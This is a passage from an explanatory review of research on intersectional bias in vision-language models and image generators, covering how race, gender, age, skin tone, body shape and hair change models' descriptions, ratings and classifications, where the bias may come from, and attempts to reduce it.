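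The significance tests call for some caution because the researchers repeated each of the eight labels 50 times to match the number of photographs. A chi-squared test that counts the repeats as separate evidence will exaggerate the certainty of its result. The 39% difference does not depend on that test. The researchers also pooled the four models for their main results, and they note that some patterns, such as attributing more guilt to white people, appeared in only some of them.

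### Reading an actual expression

Recognising a displayed emotion is a different task, because there is an intended answer. Tae, Park and Choi (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models See Emotions Like Humans?*, a draft paper, used 240 generated people, each with six expressions. The faces were Black, white or Korean, with equal numbers of women and men. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, recognised these shares of the angry and disgusted faces (the figures for white faces are derived from its overall accuracy):

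| Intended expression | Black | White | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 61% | 38% | 23% |
| Disgust | 75% | 83% | 95% |

Gemma 3 might be better at recognising anger in Black faces, or it might call Black faces angry too often. Tae and colleagues point out that distinguishing the two requires knowing how often it labelled faces angry when they were not. In their results, Gemma 3 labelled every neutral and happy face correctly, so it never mistook one for an angry face, whatever the person's race. But it misread 20 of the 80 disgusted Black faces and only 4 of the 80 disgusted Korean ones. If it called most of those 20 faces angry, a general tendency to answer "angry" for Black faces would explain both rows of the table.

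The pictures could also be responsible, because an AI image editor added the expressions and may have drawn anger more weakly on Korean faces. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) compared portraits that Western and Chinese image generators made from prompts such as a "happy" or "angry" person. It found that both sets of generators linked emotions to demographic groups in similar ways, depending on how pleasant the emotion was. Tae and colleagues had 1,000 Korean adults rate how pleasant and how intense the expressions looked, so they could check whether the angry Korean faces seemed milder to people too.

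Another open model, Llama 3.2, had different biases. On nine-point scales, Gemma 3 rated women's expressions 0.33 points less pleasant and 0.17 points more intense than men's. Llama 3.2 rated women's expressions 0.47 points less intense than men's and showed no significant difference in pleasantness.

Tae and colleagues found that accuracy differed less between racial groups for the commercial models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, than for the open ones. The gap was 3.9 percentage points for the commercial models and 9.4 to 17.1 points for the open ones. They also cite a 2026 study by Refoua and colleagues, in which GPT-4o scored above the 85th percentile of human test-takers at reading emotions from people's eyes, whether the test used white, Black or Korean faces.

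## How do skin tone, typical features and body shape affect what models write about people?

Of the three, body shape has the most consistent effect on what vision-language models write. Obese people get more insulting descriptions and lower job ratings, and in most models the penalty is about the same for women and men. Darker skin and features typical of a group also affect what models write, but whether the effect is stronger for women varies between models. Most of the models tested date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results are partly out of date.

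### Stories about 40 portraits

A model can stereotype a group without writing anything unkind, by portraying its members as more alike than those of another group. For example, it might invent varied lives for men but give most women much the same day. Lee and colleagues call this homogeneity bias. They measured it in the study mentioned earlier, in which four models wrote 50 stories about each of 40 faces. The portraits came from RADIATE, a research collection, and showed ten each of Black women, Black men, white women and white men. All had neutral expressions and the same background, lighting and pose. About 100 people rated each portrait's prototypicality, meaning how Black or white and how female or male the person looked, on a scale from 1 to 7.

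Each story was a 50-word account of "this American person's typical day". The researchers used three programs to turn the stories into vectors, compared the vectors by cosine similarity, and reported only the patterns that appeared with at least two of the programs.

Stories about women were more alike than stories about men in all four models, by at least 0.19 standard deviations. A difference of 0.19 is small. If similarities follow a bell curve, it means that a random pair of stories about women is more alike than a random pair about men about 55% of the time. Stories were also more alike when the faces looked more typical of their gender.

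Whether typicality mattered more for women depended on the model, so a result from one model may not hold for others. Typicality mattered more for women in GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3.2, but more for men in Ovis1.6. BLIP-3 showed no significant interaction between typicality and gender.

The small number of faces is also a problem. If the ten white women in the sample happened to look more alike than the ten white men, the model might write more similar stories about them, regardless of what it associates with women.

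Three models wrote more uniform stories about white people than about Black people, the opposite of what the researchers expected, and Ovis1.6 showed no significant difference. Looking more typical of one's race made a significant difference only in Llama-3.2, where it made the stories slightly less alike, and there was no sign that it mattered more for one race than the other. Lee and colleagues note that a straight line may fit these data badly, because in three models the stories became less alike at the extreme end of racial typicality.

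All four models also wrote more about basketball in stories about Black people than in stories about white people, by at least 2.7 percentage points of the text. In GPT-4 Turbo and Ovis1.6, racial typicality raised the share of text about basketball more steeply for Black faces than for white ones. This interaction is fairly trivial, because typicality means looking Black for one group and looking white for the other. If basketball simply becomes more common the more Black a face looks, the two slopes will differ.

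No topic differed consistently between the stories about women and those about men. An audit that looked only for stereotyped topics would therefore have found little gender bias and missed how similar the stories about women were to one another.

### Does darker skin make the stories more alike?

An earlier paper by Lee, Montgomery and Lai, *More Distinctively Black and Feminine Faces Lead to Increased Stereotyping* (2024), reported that GPT-4V wrote more uniform stories about lower-status racial and gender groups, and that it stereotyped people more if they looked more typically Black or feminine. Lee withdrew the paper in November 2024. The same three researchers worked on the 2025 study, which supports the claim about femininity but not the one about race.

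Lee and Jeon (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Represent Darker-Skinned Black Individuals as More Homogeneous*, used computer-generated faces that came in sets, each showing one fictional person with different degrees of apparent Blackness. They compared a lighter and a darker version of the same person, which controls for far more than a comparison of different people does. Three of the models also appear in the 2025 study:

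| Model | More racially typical faces (2025 study) | Darker-skinned Black faces (Lee and Jeon) | Larger skin-tone effect for women? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | No significant effect | More alike (0.15) | No |
| Llama-3.2 | Less alike | More alike (0.08) | Yes |
| BLIP-3 | No significant effect | Less alike (−0.10) | No |
| GPT-4o mini | Not tested | More alike (0.04) | Yes |

The effects are measured in standard deviations, and they are small. In GPT-4o mini, a random pair of stories about darker-skinned people is more alike than a random pair about lighter-skinned people only 51% of the time. Gender had a much larger effect in that model, at 0.63 standard deviations.

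In two of the models, the effect of skin tone depended on gender. In Llama-3.2, it was 0.21 larger for women than for men. Since the average effect was 0.08, this implies an effect of nearly 0.2 for Black women and roughly zero for Black men. GPT-4o mini showed the same pattern at about half the size. An audit of skin tone that ignored gender would wrongly suggest that darker skin affected stories about both men and women.

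Llama-3.2 wrote more uniform stories about darker-skinned faces in one study and less uniform stories about racially typical faces in the other. Both results can be right, because skin tone is only part of looking typical, the 2025 study included white faces, and the prompts were different. But Lee and Jeon did not measure skin tone directly. They sorted the versions by how Black people had rated them, so other features may have changed as well. Their significance tests also overstate the evidence, because 50 stories about each of two faces produce 2,500 comparisons that reuse the same 100 texts.

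### Skin tone and character traits

*Ask Me Again Differently* looked at judgments of character instead. Its benchmark, GRAS, covers gender, race, age and skin tone, and includes 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable traits, with five wordings of each question. For skin tone, it uses 1,440 photographs split evenly across the ten shades of the Monk scale. The table shows the percentage of unfavourable traits, such as "cruel" or "dishonest", for which a group's average probability of a "yes" exceeded the overall average.

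| Skin tone | PaliGemma 2 | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | Phi-4 | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lightest) | 22% | 58% | 6% | 44% | 0% |
| 5 | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| 8 | 82% | 94% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 (darkest) | 92% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 10% |

People with dark skin did badly in nearly every case, although BLIP-2 was a clear exception for the darkest shade. People with the very lightest skin also did badly, so lighter skin was not always an advantage. They were above average on only 2% to 16% of the favourable traits, whereas people with shade 5 skin were above average on at least 66%.

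Race and skin tone can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. PaliGemma 2 appeared to favour Black people, giving them above-average scores on 86% of the favourable traits and only 26% of the unfavourable ones, but it appeared to do the reverse for people with dark skin. The photographs labelled for skin tone come from a different collection that has no race labels, so these data don't allow a comparison of how the model treats darker-skinned and lighter-skinned Black people. Neither collection controlled for facial expression, and a few more frowns in one group could change its scores on many traits at once.

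The benchmark tests each attribute separately, so it cannot detect interactions between them. Its headline score, the average number of traits out of 100 with a significant difference, was between 98 and 100 for all five models. A trait counts if any of its five wordings gives p ≤ 0.05. If the five tests were independent, an unbiased model would therefore score about 23 (1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23), not 0 as the paper states. All five models scored far above 23, but the score does not measure how large the differences are.

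### 57 million descriptions

Howard and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of written descriptions, collecting over 57 million responses from five open models and fewer from GPT-4o. They used the matched scenes from *SocialCounterfactuals*, which vary race, gender and physical characteristics (obese, skinny, old, young or tattooed) two at a time. They prompted the models for a description, a backstory or five keywords, without mentioning race, gender or body type.

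Most responses were harmless. For the sets of pictures with the largest toxicity gaps, the researchers recorded which picture led to the most toxic text. In the scenes that vary race and gender, that picture showed a Black person in 40–50% of cases. If toxicity were unrelated to race, the figure would be 17%, because two of the 12 pictures in each set show Black people. In the scenes that vary physical characteristics and gender, the picture showed an obese person in 60–80% of cases, compared with an expected 20%.

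The toxicity software may react to words such as "fat", which a model might use when asked to describe someone's characteristics. This probably explains part of the result, but not all of it. When the researchers asked only for personality traits, the toxicity gap at the 90th percentile was still larger in the scenes with different body types than in those with different races, at 0.49 versus 0.17 for BakLLaVA and 0.29 versus 0.15 for LLaVA-7b. The models' words included "lazy", "selfish" and "unprofessional".

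The software is somewhat less reliable for texts that mention Black people. Human annotators agreed with the software less on these texts than on others, although they agreed with one another about as well. For example, the software flagged a description of a Black policewoman with a gun in her holster, which the annotators did not consider offensive.

The researchers also tested 4,934 real photographs. BakLLaVA's toxicity at the 90th percentile was 0.22 for Black women and 0.25 for Black men, and no higher than 0.17 for any other group. Howard and colleagues write that all five models produced the most toxic content for Black people, but their table for this prompt shows no such difference for LLaVA-13b. LLaVA-Gemma's toxicity was 0.14 for Black men and 0.11 for everyone else. GPT-4o had lower toxicity in the main test, partly because it more often refused to describe obese people.

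The shares for Black and obese people combine women and men, so they cannot show an interaction. The lists of typical words for each subgroup come closer. Models tended to connect both Black men and Black women with poverty, but used "rapper", "basketball" and "jail" for the men and "sassy", "bossy" and "curvy" for the women. Howard and colleagues scored each word by

s = log₂(rate of the word in texts about the subgroup / rate in texts about everyone else)

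and kept words with a score of at least 1, meaning that they were at least twice as common for the subgroup. GPT-4 then picked out the stereotypes. It was cautious, finding only 29% of the words that human annotators considered stereotypical or offensive, so the lists are probably too short.

A word can pass this test even when gender and race don't interact. Suppose "sassy" appears once per 10,000 words for white men, twice for white women, three times for Black men and six times for Black women. Being a woman doubles the rate for either race, and being Black triples it for either gender, so multiplying the two effects fully explains the sixfold rate for Black women. But the other three groups average two uses per 10,000 words, a third of the rate for Black women, so the word scores log₂ 3, or about 1.6, for Black women and goes on their list.

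### Which of these effects are interactions?

Howard and colleagues also asked models for five keywords about a person's characteristics and counted the words related to competence, such as those for skill or assertiveness. Relative to length, answers about obese and old people had the fewest of these words. The averages below are derived from the raw counts the researchers published for one model, InstructBLIP, across 45 occupations.

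| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Obese | 15 | 8 |
| Skinny | 16 | 21 |
| Old | 25 | 17 |
| Young | 25 | 17 |

Obese women get about 1 fewer competence word than skinny women, while obese men get about 13 fewer than skinny men. This looks like a strong interaction between gender and body shape, and the drop is larger for men in 44 of the 45 occupations and equal for bartenders. But the interaction nearly disappears when obese people are compared with young people, because the drop is then about 10 words for women and 9 for men. Women get 7 or 8 more words than men in every row except the one for skinny people. Since the dataset has no category for people of average build, the size of the interaction depends on which group obese people are compared with.

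The counts are also well above the five keywords requested, so InstructBLIP evidently wrote much more than it was asked to. Differences in response length may explain part of the gap. Old people scored as high as young people by raw count, but were among the lowest after the researchers adjusted for length.

The job ratings are easier to interpret. The models scored each person's performance at work from 1 to 10, knowing only the occupation and the picture. This is how much lower the average rating was for obese people than for skinny people of the same gender:

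| Model | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BakLLaVA | 3.78 | 5.44 | 1.66 |
| LLaVA-7b | 1.63 | 1.60 | −0.03 |
| LLaVA-13b | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.14 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.31 | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| LLaVA-Gemma | 0.15 | 0.07 | −0.08 |

In four models, the obesity penalties for women and men are similar enough that the effects of obesity and gender could simply be added together. In BakLLaVA, the penalty is larger for men. It rated obese men at 3.37 and obese women at 4.84, although skinny men and women both scored between 8.6 and 8.9. The interaction is almost the same, at 1.47 points, when the comparison group is young people instead of skinny people, so this result does not depend on the baseline.

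BakLLaVA's results also show that one measure of bias cannot replace another. It had the highest toxicity scores of the five open models in most tests, and Black people were over-represented among the worst cases. Yet it gave Black people the highest performance ratings of any race (9.4 for men and 9.5 for women) and white people the lowest (8.3 and 8.2).

Other interactions appear in the published averages, although Howard and colleagues did not test for them. BakLLaVA rated older Indian people's performance 2.7 points lower than young Indian people's, but the gap was only 0.7 points among Black people. The gaps were much smaller in the other four models, three of which also had a larger gap for Indian people than for Black people. The older Black woman applying for a job in the earlier sections might therefore do fairly well with BakLLaVA, but these pictures vary only race and age, so we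 can't tell from them how her gender would matter.

Salaries showed a similar pattern. When prompted to suggest a salary for each person, all the models that gave usable answers suggested less than average for Indian women. BakLLaVA suggested about 7,600 dollars a year less for Indian women than for Indian men, but 240 dollars more for white women than for white men.

These comparisons come from tables with hundreds of averages, so some large differences would turn up by chance. Several models agree, but this is only partly reassuring because they all saw the same generated pictures. The models' words for Indian women include "sari" and "bindi", which suggests that the image generator changed their clothes along with their race and gender. The lower salaries could therefore be a reaction to traditional dress.

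### Guessing someone's job

Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026), in *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, asked five open models to choose an occupation for people in 420 cropped photographs from FairFace. The photographs covered 14 combinations of race and gender, with 30 people in each. The 32 options ranged from accountant to "criminal". In two of the three versions of the test, the models also had to give reasons.

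The models picked "homemaker" and "social worker" more often for women, and "criminal" and "business owner" more often for men. They picked "homemaker" and "social worker" more often for Indian women than for women of any other race. This could be an interaction between gender and race, but the evidence is only suggestive, with 30 people per subgroup and no reported test of the difference.

The reasons the models gave were inconsistent. One model cited a smile as evidence that a man was an engineer and that a woman was a homemaker. One model cited a turban when it answered "criminal", and another cited a turban when it answered "homemaker". The models often mentioned dreadlocks, turbans and hijabs, but rarely anything equivalent for other groups. Desai and colleagues conclude that a model may make up the reason afterwards and may respond to cues that it does not mention. If so, changing a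 cue and seeing whether the answer changes is a much better test than asking the model why it judged someone as it did.

Asking for reasons slightly reduced the most stereotyped answers. The count for "criminal" fell from 8 to 5, which could easily be chance.

### Hair, headscarves and make-up

There is good evidence that people judge Black women by their hair. Bloomberg Law's *Bias Against Black Women's Hair May Hurt Job Hunt, Study Finds* (2020) describes a study in which 480 participants played recruiters and rated photographs of job candidates. Black women with natural hairstyles, such as afros or braids, got lower ratings for professionalism and competence than Black women with straightened hair or white women with either curly or straight hair. The Daily Herald's *Black women's natural hair may hinder job prospects, study finds* describes another of the study's experiments, in which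 two groups of 310 people saw the same Black candidate with different hair and recommended her more strongly for an interview when it was straight. White women got the same ratings with either kind of hair. The effect of hair therefore depended on race, and researchers could repeat the design with models.

The organizational psychologist who writes as janicejnice ran an informal test for *I Tested AI on Different Black Hairstyles. The Results Surprised Me*. She generated four pictures of one Black woman and four of one white woman, changing only the hairstyle in the prompt, and gave them to Amazon's Rekognition, the image recognition service Clarifai and Claude. All three rated the Black woman most professional with straight hair. Braids were her only hairstyle for which Rekognition and Clarifai returned no tags related to intelligence, but Claude rated the braids positively and rated her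 most intelligent with a short afro. Claude also rated the white woman's curls lower than her shorter, neater styles.

BET's *When AI Meets Hair Bias* presents the test as showing a bias that white women rarely face over their hair. Eight pictures are far too few to show that. The test used one face per race, the article doesn't report repeating the questions, and an image generator that redraws a woman with new hair may also alter her face. The face matching software found 0% similarity between pictures of the Black woman with a large afro and a short one, which the author interprets as a risk for Black women at passport checks. But it also found 0% similarity between pictures of the white woman with long straight hair and a bob.

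Larger studies suggest that models' descriptions of people reflect hair and dress, but they do not isolate the effect. When Fraser and Kiritchenko had LLaVA describe their 200 matched images, the words it associated with Black people included "dreadlock", "braid" and "headscarf", as well as "low income". *VisBias* (2025) found that "hijab" and "makeup" were among the words that distinguished GPT-4V's descriptions of women from its descriptions of white men. "Hijab" also distinguished descriptions of Middle Eastern people from those of white men in every model listed.

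A model can accurately mention a headscarf that is in the picture, but drawing conclusions about the woman from it is a problem. In the study by Howard and colleagues, the words associated with Middle Eastern women included "hijab" and "veil", but also "devout", "conservative" and, in one model, "oppressive". The scarf may have prompted those words, or the model may also use them for Middle Eastern women with bare heads. Testing this would require showing the model the same woman with and without a scarf, and doing the same for women of other races. A German investigation from 2021, mentioned in the write-up of the hairstyle test, came closer to this. It added head coverings and glasses to videos of job applicants, and the AI's assessments changed.

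The evidence on make-up is even weaker, because how often a word appears in descriptions of women does not show whether wearing make-up changes a judgment. Kolli and colleagues used a more suitable method, adding lipstick to a face and changing nothing else. Comparing the effect of that change across races, ages and genders would show whether make-up helps some groups more than others.

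## Where do these interactions come from?

These interactions could come from a model's training pictures, the people who labelled them, or the way the model processes images. There is some evidence for each explanation, but most of it concerns gender, age or race separately, so applying it to combinations is largely an inference. Image generators may add to the problem, because they already link beauty with virtue in the faces they produce.

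### Older women are scarce in online pictures

Women look younger than men in pictures on the internet. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos. The researchers searched Google for thousands of social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and paid people to judge the gender and age of the faces that came up. These people judged the women to be younger than the men. Such judgments can be wrong, but the gap also appeared among celebrities whose ages are public. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on the film site IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia.

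Census data show no such gap in the American workforce. In sales, women were older than men in every census year examined, but Google's pictures showed the men as older.

Datasets for face analysis have similar gaps. In UTKFace, women are about 5 years younger than men on average, although software assigned the ages and may have underestimated some women's. One aim of FairFace is to represent races equally, but combinations of attributes are still very uneven. Krug and Stober (2025), in *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, counted 2,972 pictures of white women in their twenties in FairFace's training set and only 22 of Middle Eastern women over 70.

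A shortage of older women in the training pictures should make a model less accurate on them, but it doesn't by itself make the model judge them less favourably. Suppose the word "skilled" appears in the captions of 10% of the pictures of every subgroup. A model trained on these captions should not link the word more closely with older men than with older women, even if there are ten times as many pictures of the men. It would learn that link only if the word appeared in a larger share of the captions for older men.

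Guilbeault and colleagues found a weak pattern of this kind. The higher an occupation's status, the more likely Google's pictures were to show its men as older than its women. But the correlation was only 0.08, so status accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

They looked for a similar bias in ChatGPT, using text alone, by having it write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names. The women it invented were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. ChatGPT then scored résumés from 1 to 100. It generally preferred older applicants, but each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, or about 1.6 points over 40 years. This interaction between age and gender is small, and young women scored higher than young men. The experiment doesn't show that skewed pictures cause the same interaction in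 a model that judges faces.

### Does the choice of training data affect bias?

A more direct test is to compare models that learned from different data. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, did this with 131 CLIP models and 26 training datasets. For each picture or word that represents a social group, they calculated an association score, s. This is its average cosine similarity to pleasant items minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. They then compared two groups, such as young and old people:

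d = (average s for group 1 − average s for group 2) / standard deviation of s across both groups

If the averages are 0.03 and 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.04, d is 0.5.

A regression predicted d from each model's training dataset, dataset size, architecture and number of parameters. Only the dataset made a significant difference. d was 0.31 to 0.61 higher for models trained on eight other families of datasets than for models trained on the CC12M dataset. It was highest for DFN, whose creators used a neural network to select high-quality pairs of images and captions. The creators of CC12M had replaced people's names in the captions with the word "person". Ghate and colleagues suspect this reduced bias but did not test it.

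These differences reflect more than social bias, because the regression also includes tests that compare flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons. A dataset that gives a model a stronger preference for flowers will therefore also appear more biased. Developers who filter their data more carefully may also train their models differently in other ways.

Some of the biases were also the reverse of the usual human stereotypes. When the researchers compared pictures of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, the models on average linked Black people and older people more closely with the pleasant words. This setup is the closest to the CLIP experiments on faces described earlier.

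Dataset size made no significant difference, although it did matter in the comparison of 43 CLIP models described earlier. That study looked at specific traits such as trustworthiness, so both results may be right. Ghate and colleagues tested race, gender and age separately, so their results support the general claim that data matters but don't show that data causes interactions.

### Labels that pass on the raters' opinions

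Human labels can contain an interaction before any model learns from them. *Person Perception Biases Exposed* (2020) re-examined First Impressions, a dataset for which annotators compared two people and chose the one who better fitted a trait. They tended to choose the more attractive person, and did so more often when the difference in attractiveness was larger. They also tended to favour older men and younger women. A model trained on these choices could learn that age helps men and hurts women. The analysis used pairs of white people, so it can't show whether the pattern varies by race.

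Another example is CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity pictures with a label for whether each person is attractive. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) found that, for women, this label is tied more narrowly to youth and a feminine style. Such labels could help explain why a beauty filter changed models' answers more for women, but this is speculative because vision-language models learn mainly from captions.

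People may also label the same expression differently on men and women. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) matched expressions by the movements of individual facial muscles and reported systematic differences in how annotators labelled them. It cites psychological studies in which raters tended to see women as happier and recognised anger more quickly on men's faces.

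An audit can easily miss this kind of bias. Suppose annotators label the same slight smile "happy" on 60% of women and 50% of men. A classifier that reproduces every label will have the same 10-point gap, yet an auditor who checks it against those labels will find it 100% accurate for both genders.

*Mitigating Bias in Facial Analysis Systems by Incorporating Label Diversity* (2022) provides the best evidence that models pick up bias from labels. The researchers trained several models on the same CelebA pictures, some with the original human labels of attractiveness and others with labels based on geometric rules such as facial symmetry or the golden ratio. The geometric models showed much less gender bias on the study's fairness measure. Since the pictures were the same, the labels must account for the difference. This doesn't mean that the golden ratio is a better guide to beauty, and the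 comparison covers only gender.

Labels are a less direct explanation for CLIP and chatbots. But people also write captions, and they may call a young woman "gorgeous" and an older man "distinguished". If they do so often enough, captions could have much the same effect as biased ratings.

### What happens inside the model?

Krug and Stober studied three older image recognition networks trained to name objects and animals. Developers often use such networks as a starting point for new software, including software for faces. The researchers gave the networks FairFace pictures of people from 126 subgroups (seven races, nine age groups and two genders) and recorded the activations, the numbers that each layer produces for each picture.

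Average activations differed most by age. Differences between women and men appeared mainly from ages 10 to 59, perhaps because hairstyles, make-up and facial hair differ more at those ages. Race had a weaker effect, and the networks produced similar activations for Latino, white, Indian and Middle Eastern people. In one network, men of different races were hard to tell apart in their thirties but easier in their sixties. The information a network carries about gender or race can therefore depend on age, which could lead to interactions in software built on it.

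Krug and Stober also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the subgroup from the activations. The probes did well on their training pictures but poorly on new ones, so they may largely have memorised the faces. The finding about age therefore rests mainly on maps of the activations, which the researchers compared by eye. Telling ages apart is not unfair in itself, because any age estimator has to do it.

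Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, traced gender associations through the layers of four vision-language models. They generated pictures of people at work in 15 occupations, with the face hidden or missing and no visible sign of gender. When asked to describe the pictures, three of the models almost never mentioned a gender. When required to guess, all four usually answered "male". They gave that answer for hairdressers 88 to 97% of the time, although 92% of American hairdressers are women.

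These models divide a picture into patches and represent each patch as a vector, which changes from layer to layer. The researchers converted these vectors into a form that they could compare with word vectors. For each patch, they found the 20 closest words in a balanced list of male and female terms, such as "father" and "mother", and calculated

score = (number of female words − number of male words) / 20

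A patch with 14 female and 6 male words scores 0.4. The picture's overall score is the average score of the 5% of patches with the strongest associations in either direction.

Pictures of firefighters had male scores in all the layers. Pictures of florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers had female scores in the middle layers. Those scores fell sharply towards the last layer and sometimes became male. Marin-Llobet and colleagues interpret this as suppression of the female association. They found a milder version of the pattern in a model that had not had instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, so it probably begins in the earlier training on large amounts of data.

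To test whether the middle layers affect the answer, the researchers removed the gender direction from the image vectors at one of those layers, much as others removed gender from changes to hair length in generated faces. The share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses and from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers. Each occupation had only 20 pictures, so the change for nurses was seven pictures, but the result supports the claim that gender information in the middle layers influences the answer.

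The test does not show why the female association weakens in later layers. Models of this kind produce their answer from the vectors of the text that follows the picture, and the image vectors cannot affect that answer after the last layer. The final part of the weakening could therefore accompany a "male" answer without causing it.

If models fall back on "male" when they are unsure, missing cues could cause more errors for women than for men. Suppose a classifier answers "woman" only when it detects make-up or long hair, and poor lighting hides these cues in 30% of women's pictures. The same poor lighting in men's pictures would cause no extra errors, while the error rate for women would rise by 30 points. This would fit the errors on short-haired women in real portraits, but the connection is only a plausible guess because Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested neither faces nor race.

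### Generated faces that link beauty with virtue

If training pictures are part of the problem, the pictures that AI systems generate matter too. For *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) made 26,400 faces with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. Their captions, such as "Front photo of a trustworthy Black woman", combined three races, two genders and five adjectives (attractive, happy, intelligent, sociable and trustworthy) or their opposites. Each version made 200 faces for every combination, plus 200 neutral faces for each race and gender group from captions without an adjective.

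The researchers cropped the pictures to the face and converted them into vectors with CLIP and with ArcFace, a face recognition model. Their first measure for each adjective and group was

L = average distance to "unattractive" faces − average distance to "attractive" faces

If "intelligent" Asian women are on average 9 units from the unattractive Asian women and 7 from the attractive ones, L is 2. A positive L means the faces are closer to the attractive ones. In both versions, L was positive for the good traits and negative for the bad ones, and every result was statistically significant except the one for sociable Asian men.

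The second measure, C, summarises the strength of this link for each group. It is the average correlation between the vectors of attractive faces and those of faces with good traits, minus the average correlation between attractive faces and faces with bad traits. With CLIP's vectors, the results included:

| | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.084 | 0.052 |
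| Black women | 0.053 | 0.061 |
| White women | 0.013 | 0.051 |
| White men | 0.023 | 0.065 |

Doh and colleagues conclude that the link is substantially stronger for women. With ArcFace's vectors, women had stronger links than men in the newer version of the generator. But with CLIP's vectors, white men had the strongest link of any group, and white women's link went from very weak to about as strong as Asian women's. The effect of race and gender therefore depends on the generator's version and the vectors used to measure it.

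The faces may also resemble each other for reasons unrelated to a halo effect. If the generator draws both "happy" and "attractive" people with a smile, their faces will be similar even if it does not associate happiness with beauty. That explanation is less convincing for "intelligent", but nobody rated how attractive any of the faces looked. The significance tests reuse each face in hundreds of pairs, so they overstate the certainty of the results.

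### Gender classifiers and unhappy women

Doh and colleagues then gave the faces to three gender classifiers. Two of them did far worse on women's faces when the caption contained a negative adjective. For faces from the older version of Stable Diffusion, they classified these shares of the women correctly:

| Adjective in the caption | InsightFace | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 84.8% | 68.7% |
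| Unhappy | 28.5% | 11.3% |
| Intelligent | 76.2% | 64.0% |
| Unintelligent | 32.8% | 18.5% |

DeepFace was right about at least 98.5% of the men for every adjective. Changing "happy" to "unhappy" therefore lowered its accuracy by 57.4 percentage points for women and by at most 1.5 for men, so the interaction was at least 55.9 points. The third classifier, FairFace, which shares its name with the dataset, was much more reliable and got at least 91% of the women right for every adjective.

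Race made a large difference too. On faces from the newer version, InsightFace correctly judged 58.5% of Black women when the caption had no adjective, but only 1% (2 of 200) when it described them as unhappy.

The researchers took the caption's gender as the correct answer, so a classifier could be marked wrong because the generator had drawn a man instead of a woman. This probably explains few of the errors, because the FairFace classifier labelled nearly all of the same faces female.

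It is less clear which feature caused the errors. In their 2025 study of the older version, Doh and colleagues noted that the women in most of the negative categories tended to look older and to frown or keep a neutral expression. These women also tended to wear no make-up, particularly if they were Asian. Doh and colleagues suggest that the lack of make-up may matter most, which would fit the IBM team's findings on real portraits. They didn't vary age, expression and make-up separately, so the experiment can't show that attractiveness itself affects accuracy.

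### Can generated images make the bias worse?

The newer version of Stable Diffusion made sharper pictures but showed a narrower range of ages. Its men and women both looked younger, and captions with positive adjectives tended to produce younger people, especially women. An "unhappy" woman from the older version mostly just looked sad, whereas one from the newer version also tended to look older and less groomed. When the caption had no adjective, the newer version's women were closer to the "attractive" faces, but its men were not, as measured by CLIP's vectors. The FairFace classifier estimated the ages, and it may itself be biased.

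The developers' filters may have contributed. According to Doh and colleagues, the newer version's documentation describes ranking the training pictures by aesthetic quality, which could remove older or plainer faces. That would fit the higher bias that Ghate and colleagues found in models trained on filtered data. But the developers haven't published the training data, and the two versions also differ in architecture and scale, so the filters' role remains an inference.

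Image generators can also exaggerate an imbalance in their training data. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which women made up about 10% of the people generated for the word "engineer", compared with 25% in the training pictures.

If developers then train new models on generated pictures, the bias could grow from one generation of models to the next. Suppose women are 5 years younger than men in real pictures, and a generator widens whatever age gap it learns by 20%. If a share p of the next training set consists of generated pictures, the new gap is

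new gap = (1 − p) × 5 + p × 1.2 × old gap

With p = 30%, the gap grows to 5.3 years in the next training set and eventually settles at about 5.5. With p = 70%, it settles at about 9.4 years. Above 83%, it grows without limit. In this simple model, feedback widens the gap substantially only when most training pictures are generated.

Some feedback between models already exists. The developers of the newer Stable Diffusion trained it on captions written by a vision-language model, so any bias in how that model describes people could affect the faces Stable Diffusion learns to draw.

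Pictures can also influence the people who write captions and labels. In an experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, 459 Americans searched Google for pictures, either of occupations or of unrelated things such as apples. For the same occupation, participants who had chosen a picture of a woman gave an average age estimate 5.5 years lower than participants who had chosen a picture of a man. The experiment used ordinary search results, and Doh and colleagues did not train a new model on their generated faces, so neither study tested the whole loop.

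## Can these effects be reduced, and when should a model decline to answer?

Developers can reduce intersectional bias by retraining a model, correcting its vectors or adding instructions to the prompt. In tests so far, none of these has removed the bias, and some have made it worse for particular models or groups. A model should decline questions such as whether a stranger looks like a criminal, because a face cannot support any answer, even a less biased one.

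### Retraining on matched pictures

If CLIP learned skewed associations from its training pictures, further training on balanced pictures might weaken them. Howard and colleagues tested this with *SocialCounterfactuals*, their set of matched generated pictures. They retrained CLIP and two similar models, ALIP and FLAVA, on about 80% of the occupations and tested them on the rest. The table shows the average MaxSkew, which measures over-representation in search results, before and after retraining.

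| Attributes varied | CLIP | ALIP | FLAVA |
|---|---|---|---|
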